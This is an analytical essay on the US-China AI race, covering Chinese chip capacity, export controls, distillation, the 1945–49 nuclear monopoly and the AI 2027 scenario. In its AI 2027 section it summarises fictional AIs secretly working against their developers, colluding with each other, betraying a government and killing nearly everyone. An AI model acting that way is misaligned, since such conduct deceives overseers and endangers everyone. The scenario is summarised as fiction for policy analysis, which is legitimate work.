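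Huawei has installed these chips at its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and chip performance. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the site had cost $6.4 billion and had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

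Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million around then, so Horinger's capacity would fall to less than 4% of the leading site's. These are forecasts, and American projects can also run late, but Horinger would have to grow far faster than planned to keep its present position.

The developer DeepSeek reportedly wants Huawei chips for a larger, one-gigawatt Chinese data centre, also in Inner Mongolia (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, filling it would take nearly half a million H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's likely output in 2026.

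### Suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Neither the US nor China can make frontier AI chips alone. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best chips using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are leading suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China has relied on several of the same firms. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

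ASML, TSMC and South Korea's memory makers give their governments some leverage over both the United States and China. The Dutch government could badly weaken the American controls by letting ASML sell its best machines to China, and South Korea could do the same by allowing sales of high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan could do even more damage, since a halt at TSMC would stop much of the American AI build-out. Washington therefore needs its partners' cooperation, and they might reasonably ask for a say in how it uses the resulting lead.

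They would struggle to use this leverage against the United States because their companies depend on American customers and technology, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military support. They can probably bargain over exemptions and timing, but not over whether to have controls. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, although a supply interruption in Taiwan would hurt both.

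### Researchers and papers

China is much stronger in research than in chips. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, it leads the world in AI papers, citations and patents, while the United States produces more of the top models and more influential patents. Paper counts are a weak guide to frontier research, because the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. But they suggest China has plenty of people who can understand and improve on a new method once they hear of it.

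The same survey found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. The country already has many researchers, so its laboratories won't quickly run out of staff. But export controls can't make up for the loss of people who decide not to come, some of whom will presumably work for competitors.

### How far behind Chinese models are

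The gap is smallest on preference rankings, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question and a formula turns the votes into ratings. The 2.7% American lead in March 2026 comes from such a ranking. With ratings near 1,500, that lead is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the gap in months using the testing company Artificial Analysis's composite index, which combines many tests into one score. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

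Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The gap between the two countries would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better closed model, and larger if American companies had stronger unreleased models.

### Why a large gap in chips produces a small gap in models

Even a large advantage in compute gives a country only a limited lead in time. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the leader has seven times the follower's compute, both countries' compute grows at this rate, and nothing except compute matters, the follower would reach the leader's present level in about 17 months (log 7 ÷ log 4.1 years).

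The measured gap is much shorter than that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. Part of that difference may not be real, since smuggled and rented chips could give them more compute than the ownership figures indicate. National totals also include the many chips that never train a frontier model.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, probably explains some of the rest. A developer sends the leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is far cheaper than discovering the same abilities by trial and error, because the leading developer has already paid for the failed trials. It needs only ordinary access to the model, so chip controls do little to prevent it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more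 than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Distillation can help a developer catch up but is a poor way to overtake, because the developer needs a better model to learn from. The developer also can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use. If American companies kept their best systems private, the gap with Chinese developers might widen, though the American companies would also lose revenue.

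Published methods have a similar effect, because once a paper shows that a technique works, other developers can use it without repeating the failed experiments. Chip scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to get more from each chip. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects China's changing chip supply with the spread of compute-efficient open-weight models. But published efficiency gains also help the leader, which can apply them to far more chips.

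The choice of test also matters. Two models may both answer an easy question very well, so a preference vote on it won't show which would do better on a hard one. Developers can also train for well-known tests. The longer gap in cybersecurity might mean that the ability to do demanding practical tasks is harder to copy, but this evidence comes from only one field.

None of these tests measures how many copies of a model a country can run. With a seventh of the chips, China could run about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model. This difference could matter a great deal during a takeoff, when the number of AI systems doing research might determine how quickly the next model arrives.

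### Whether the controls work

The best evidence for the controls is Huawei's output. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight restrictions, argues that Chinese companies can't make AI chips at scale because of American and allied controls on equipment. SMIC's difficulties fit this argument well. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes SMIC's poor yields (the share of chips that work) partly to the controls, but also to immature processes and the inherent difficulty of making large chips.

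The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, since by Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output. The paper's warning about Nvidia's H200 chips is more persuasive. Three million of them would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and could have helped its developers close the remaining gap. Anthropic is among those who want tighter controls to widen the US lead.

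Opponents of the controls argue that they create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI compute in China, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's sales. Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Huang (2026), in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* to the Senate, said that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, a position that also serves Nvidia's commercial interests. In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese firms had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

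The executive's claim is hard to reconcile with an output below 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's rising share of the Chinese market is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a domestic supplier gains share whenever imports stop, even if it makes no more chips. Developers have good reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

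In 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington offered it, which suggests that China wants a domestic chip industry with or without American controls. This also undermines the argument that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American ones. The controls may still have made a domestic industry more urgent and given Huawei more customers, and the extra revenue and experience should help Huawei improve.

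How much a Chinese push towards self-sufficiency in chips matters depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so such a push will probably come too late to close the gap this decade. If the race lasts well beyond 2030, the United States may have given up sales and influence for only a temporary shortage of chips in China.

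## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest historical case to one state alone holding a new and decisive weapon. The monopoly gave the United States much less than dominance, and it ended years before American intelligence expected.

### A race against a programme that had stalled

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, began as a race against Germany. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), these fears peaked in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in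 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

The Germans knew roughly as much as the Americans. But at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they couldn't manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They carried on with small-scale reactor research.

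By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that the United States couldn't treat this as final while some reports still contradicted it. It is hard to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist, so almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could have met this standard. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, an Allied mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

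Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Colleagues with doubts most often said they stayed because they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral qualms.

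Starting the project was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1941. The events of 1944 are a better warning for AI because they show that people who join a race out of fear may find other reasons to continue once the fear proves groundless.

### How many bombs there were, and whether they could reach a target

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

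| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but shows the same pattern of a very small stockpile that grew quickly after 1947.

The United States would also have struggled to deliver the bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the military balance in these years, reports that 30 to 35 bombers could carry them until mid-1948. These bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so readying the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year and ordered a practice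 attack, in which no crew hit the target. The typical miss was nearly two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces, kept the bombs. In July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, President Harry Truman refused to transfer them to the military. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, quotes Truman telling the defence chiefs that "this isn't a military weapon", on the grounds that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Truman didn't rule out using it, though. A policy paper he tacitly approved that September left the decision to the president, and warned that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the bomb might encourage aggression.

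The Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. Western governments could muster about ten in Europe in early 1949. American planners expected to retreat from the continent, bomb Soviet industry over a long campaign, and then raise an army to fight their way back. Even in 1950, when the United States had 299 bombs, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* doubted that destroying every planned target would make Moscow seek terms or keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe. The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defines it.

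### What the monopoly obtained

Stalin avoided direct confrontation with the United States until 1948. He accepted Truman's refusal of an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew Soviet troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped Soviet demands on Turkey over the Black Sea straits. The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and a Soviet-backed coup gave Communists full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

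The monopoly's biggest test came in June 1948, when it didn't deter the Soviet Union from cutting the land routes to the western-occupied sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States, Britain and France were about to create a West German state, and Stalin wanted to stop them or, failing that, to push them out of the city.

Soviet forces were nevertheless careful during the Berlin blockade. They let Western aircraft fly in supplies and didn't jam their radar, which could have badly disrupted the flights. Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes, and some trade from the Soviet zone continued. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in 1949 and confirmed Western rights of access to the city. He had not prevented the creation of a West German state.

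*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to fear of atomic attack, but concedes that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders weighing an American nuclear response during the crisis. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, including that the Soviet Union was still recovering from the last one. Washington's best-known signal was also weaker than it looked. The United States sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, according to EUCOM's *History of Bombers in Europe*, but so few B-29s were equipped for atomic bombs that at most about half of those sent could have carried them. The monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious, without persuading it to give up anything it considered vital.

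The monopoly also gave Stalin a strong reason to end it. He told Soviet scientists, "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world. The balance has been broken," and ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

### Why the United States did not strike first

Some American airpower theorists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States with a strategic air attack. The historian Gentile describes this idea of preventive war as widespread, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans held strongly to the ideal of never striking first. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that the American advantage would probably never be greater, so waiting could only make things worse. By then the idea was causing public trouble for Truman, who tried to quiet officials after the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson in the controversy.

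Attacking the Soviet Union never made military sense for the United States during its nuclear monopoly. In 1946, when the monopoly was most secure, the United States had nine bombs. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. At any point, an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which the United States couldn't have stopped.

Truman's moral objections were sincere, but the military risks might have prevented a first strike on their own. We can therefore learn little from this case about what a government would do if its monopoly let it win quickly and with few losses.

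### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the plan, which drew on an earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. An Atomic Development Authority would control nuclear production, research and technical information worldwide, and inspectors would check for violations.

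The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left out enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no Security Council member could veto, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the weapons instead, and in July he rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains one objection, which was that the controlling body would decide by majority vote and the United States had the majority.

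The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection and given up its programme while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, only the United States would have had nuclear weapons. Under a ban without reliable inspection, however, the United States might have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet programme continued in secret. Any plan for a verified AI slowdown also has to address who takes the first risk.

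The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better sequence for disarmament and international controls. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already under way, and American scientists would still have known how to make bombs after the United States promised to disarm.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, American intelligence had repeated its forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible.

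The analysts' main mistake was to conclude that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet programme back. The Americans and British had taken control of the best ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Prewar geological surveys also suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals and using ore that was often only 1–2% uranium.

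The analysts trusted the geological surveys over evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American production was 3–5 tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use, and the shipments would have allowed the Soviets to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

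This precedent is a reason for caution about judging China's AI programme by counting its chips. An estimate of a scarce input can miss hidden supplies and underestimate how well a determined rival uses low-quality ones.

Espionage saved the Soviets time as well. Their first bomb may have been very similar to the one the Americans dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lynceans. Captured and recruited German scientists also helped, and the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work. But even with stolen designs, they still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, and they spent four years and a great deal of scarce money doing so.

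### The missile gap

Less than a decade later, American experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet progress. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising the White House, warned of a coming "missile gap." The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own.

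In 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but had decided against a large early build-up. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation at the time, later wrote that the fear of a Soviet lead in missiles had rested on an illusion.

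The United States would surely have built such missiles anyway, but it probably built them several years sooner than it needed to, and the rush may have provoked the Soviet Union to build more. American forecasters overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and the Soviet missile force, but underestimated Soviet progress towards a bomb, so no simple rule can correct such estimates. Inspectors on the ground corrected the German estimate and better intelligence corrected the missile estimate, but in both cases the crash programme was already well advanced.

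### How well the comparison fits AI

People draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects governments to take control of advanced AI much as the United States did with the bomb. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they oppose a government crash programme because rivals might try to stop it (Fortune, 2025). They propose deterrence instead.

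*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts the comparison if AI is one system that can act as an oracle and an army, but not if it is more like electricity, an input to thousands of products. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point and adds that secret, centralised development would concentrate power in a way that harms democracy. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

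The largest difference between the American nuclear monopoly and a lead in AI is that a bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb. The American stockpile grew because factories produced more material, and extra bombs eventually added little. TIME argued that 500 would be as decisive as 50,000. In an AI takeoff, a lead might grow quickly, and it isn't clear where extra capability would stop being useful. In this respect, a leader in AI could probably gain more than the United States did from 1945 to 1949.

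Theft could end an AI monopoly in days, because a state could run a stolen model on chips it already has. The Soviets had to build an entire industry before they could use a stolen bomb design.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas the US government owned the bomb from the beginning. The Observer Research Foundation's *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea* treats this difference as a reason to reject the analogy between AI and the bomb. The objection is weaker if a government can take over development once the technology looks decisive.

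A government could also use a lead in AI more easily than Truman could use the atomic bomb. The bomb was useful only for mass killing, and Truman found it very hard to turn into bargaining power. A government with far better AI than its rivals could break into their networks, improve its own weapons or outcompete other economies without making a decision as terrible as dropping an atomic bomb. Truman's restraint is therefore weak evidence that a future leader in AI would hold back.

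## The AI 2027 scenario and how a short lead could become dominance

A lead in AI might grow in a way the American lead in nuclear weapons couldn't, because AI can help researchers build better AI. The best-known account of what could follow is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, about the next few years. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

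### The American–Chinese plot

The leading American developer in the story is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind. The Chinese government then merges the country's AI research around DeepCent and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the model from each. The theft takes less than two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections.

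By August, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. DeepCent is only two months behind. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. China wants an arms-control treaty, but its approaches fail. Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario describes a different ending for each choice.

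In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. Both countries let their AIs direct a huge military and industrial build-up. In 2029 the AIs arrange a peace that is really a bargain between themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

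In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to weaker models that people can monitor, and loses its lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the other American developers' compute to OpenBrain, giving it five times China's compute, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again. DeepCent's AI, whose goals don't include China's interests, betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a coup removes the Chinese Communist Party, and other countries join a world government under obvious American control.

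Neither ending shows a government using a lead of a few months to defeat a competent rival. In the race ending, the United States has the lead, but both countries lose to their own AIs. In the slowdown ending, the United States gives up its lead and still wins, because of its compute and because China's AI betrays China. The AI Futures Project nevertheless concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage, so the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The case for that conclusion has to rest on the scenario's underlying mechanism rather than its plot.

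### How the authors have changed their dates

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They then pushed those dates back. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029. Automated coding here means the point at which a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April he brought his median forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

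In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project put progress at 70–90% of that pace.

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow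 down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027.

Forecasts that move by more than a year within a few months are fragile. But these have moved back towards the scenario's original timeline, so its dates are no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

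When AI takes over part of the work of AI research, progress speeds up. This gives the leader a better AI researcher, which speeds up progress again. The AI Futures Project measures this with a multiplier, which compares how fast a company improves its algorithms with how fast it would do so without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week produces as much progress as a week and a half would without AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

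Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster, and the follower gets the same speedup when it reaches the same point. The table shows progress from that point, measured in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
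| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

After three months the leader is ahead by 30 months of progress at the old pace, ten times its original lead. But the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. So the lead is decisive only if the leader can use its better AI to do something the follower can't prevent, or can't undo three months later.

AI 2027 estimates that a tenfold speed-up in research would make overall AI progress only about five times as fast. About half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute, and in the scenario only the algorithms improve faster. The gap in the example would therefore be 15 months rather than 30.

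The follower may also never speed up as much as the leader. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has 10, mainly because DeepCent has less compute. Each month then widens the gap by 15 months of algorithmic progress at the old pace, and the lead in time starts to grow too. But more compute doesn't always help this much. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but this gives it a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, so its research is only a third faster.

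The gap closes if progress hits a ceiling. If ordinary researchers could make another five to ten years of progress before running into diminishing returns and physical limits, AIs at a multiplier of 100 would make that progress in 18 to 36 days, as the authors point out. With a ceiling at 60 months of progress in the table's example, the leader would reach it after six months and the follower after nine, and they would be equal from then on.

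The lead a state would need for dominance, called *D* in the earlier example about pausing for safety work, depends on the pace of progress. Suppose dominance required a gap of 60 months of progress at the old pace, a figure chosen only for illustration. *D* would then be five years at the old pace, six months at ten times that pace, and about five weeks at fifty times. People who expect a fast takeoff can therefore reasonably treat a small lead as important, at least if capability turns into power without much delay.

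Faster research also multiplies one company's lead over others in the same country. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an alternative scenario from the AI Futures Project, the leading American developer is only about a month ahead of its domestic competitors. If research moves ten times faster, that month is worth about ten months of progress at the old pace. One company could pull far ahead of its domestic rivals, and perhaps become too powerful for the government to supervise, before any state dominated another.

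### How a gap in capability becomes power

Cyberattack is probably the fastest way to turn a short lead into dominance, because it doesn't require any new factories. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks eventually slow Chinese AI research by 40%. If the two sides would otherwise progress at the same speed, that adds 0.4 months to the lead every month, or nearly five months in a year. But the two sides are deadlocked for part of the story, because each has secured its data centres well enough to keep the other out.

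The economic route is slower but wouldn't require an attack on anyone. Superintelligent AIs would direct people to convert existing factories to make robots, which would then build better factories. The AI Futures Project imagines a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 and a robot economy that could double on its own in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the world economy. It points out that a car factory produces about its own weight in cars within a year. For a short treatment, it recommends the work of Forethought, a research group that calls this kind of growth an "industrial explosion".

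Tom Davidson (2025) of Forethought argues in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* that one country could. Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, the one that starts first keeps pulling away.

The effect of a head start depends on how quickly the economies double. If one of two otherwise equal robot economies starts three months earlier, it is only 19% larger when both double every year, but eight times as large when they double every month and about 8,000 times as large when they double every week. A three-month lead therefore does little to secure economic dominance at the scenario's growth rate, but is overwhelming at rates nobody has experienced.

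A country could also outgrow the others if they never got the technology. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world economy. If it doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the world's output after about eight and a half years. The United States would have to keep the technology from everyone else for most of a decade, a far stronger assumption than a lead of a few months.

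Military superiority could come from better weapons or from more of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the RAND Corporation's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) separate the problem of a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to respond, from that of a gradual shift in the foundations of national power. They take the possibility of such a weapon seriously, but argue that historically an institution's ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. If that holds for AI, a country that trails in research could still overtake the leader if its army and economy are more adaptable.

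### What could stop a short lead from becoming decisive

AI researchers need compute for experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it. The scenario already accounts for much of this limit. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. The real speedup could be even smaller. If a third of a project is spent waiting for experiments that can't be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers would need a third of the original time to finish it. AIs might reduce this delay by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to include the training needed to make use of each improvement, which led it to predict somewhat slower takeoffs.

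Physical production is slower than software development. Converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, according to the AI Futures Project, so a three-month head start would yield about 300,000 robots. China builds more than twice as many cars as the United States and could probably convert more factories once it had the designs. Slow production would limit how much the leader could build before the follower caught up and would give the follower months of warning, but it wouldn't erase the lead on its own, because the follower's production would be slow too.

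A follower could erase the leader's advantage in a day by stealing its best model. If the leader's research ran at ten times the old pace, a model three months ahead would represent 30 months of work at the old pace, so stealing it would save the follower far more work than stealing a model does now. A stolen model would also go out of date faster. If the leader then worked at 25 times the old pace and the follower at 10, the gap would return to 30 months of old-pace work in two months. In a very fast takeoff, a follower might therefore gain little from a single theft but would gain a great deal from a spy who could keep sending home new algorithms.

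Nuclear weapons are also an obstacle to dominance, because a state can destroy its rival's cities without matching its technology. To dominate China, the United States would have to disable nearly all of China's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, or be confident of intercepting any that survived. Outgrowing China's economy would not remove the nuclear threat. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI warns that China might realise it is losing and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons, before the American advantage is complete.

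It can't be ruled out that a superintelligence would eventually develop sensors, missile defences or cyberattacks good enough to make such an arsenal useless. But the leader would have to trust systems untested in a real war, and with a failure rate of just 1% it could lose several cities. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the best reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough for dominance, even if the rest of the mechanism works. However, deterrence protects a rival's survival better than its influence, and a state decades behind might still have to accept most of what the leader wanted.

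The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the world. They argue that after a better method is invented, somebody still has to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. On this view, a country whose laboratories were 30 months ahead could have almost no lead in the practical use of AI.

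This argument is convincing for hospitals and most of the economy. It is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model on its own code the same day. It is also weaker for cyberattacks, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything. Governments that believe they are in a race may also accept risks that a hospital wouldn't, as both governments do in the scenario when they hand their weapons programmes to AI.

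### The assumptions that matter most

The conclusion depends most on how far research speeds up and for how long. Evidence from 2026 supports the early part of this speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

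The evidence comes from a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. Doubling the pace is also a much smaller speedup than multiplying it by ten or fifty. At twice the old pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace, which is useful but far short of world dominance.

A decisive lead also requires keeping the follower from copying the leader, but the evidence suggests that the leader can't do this. The two countries' models are still only months apart. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet secure themselves even against current AI agents, so their security was worse than AI 2027 had predicted for OpenBrain. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in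 the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

On the other hand, China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario, and its share of compute is about what AI 2027 predicted. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress. If so, China's small lag is weak evidence of how fast it could advance alone. Greater secrecy could then lengthen the American lead, but only if American companies also became much better at preventing theft.

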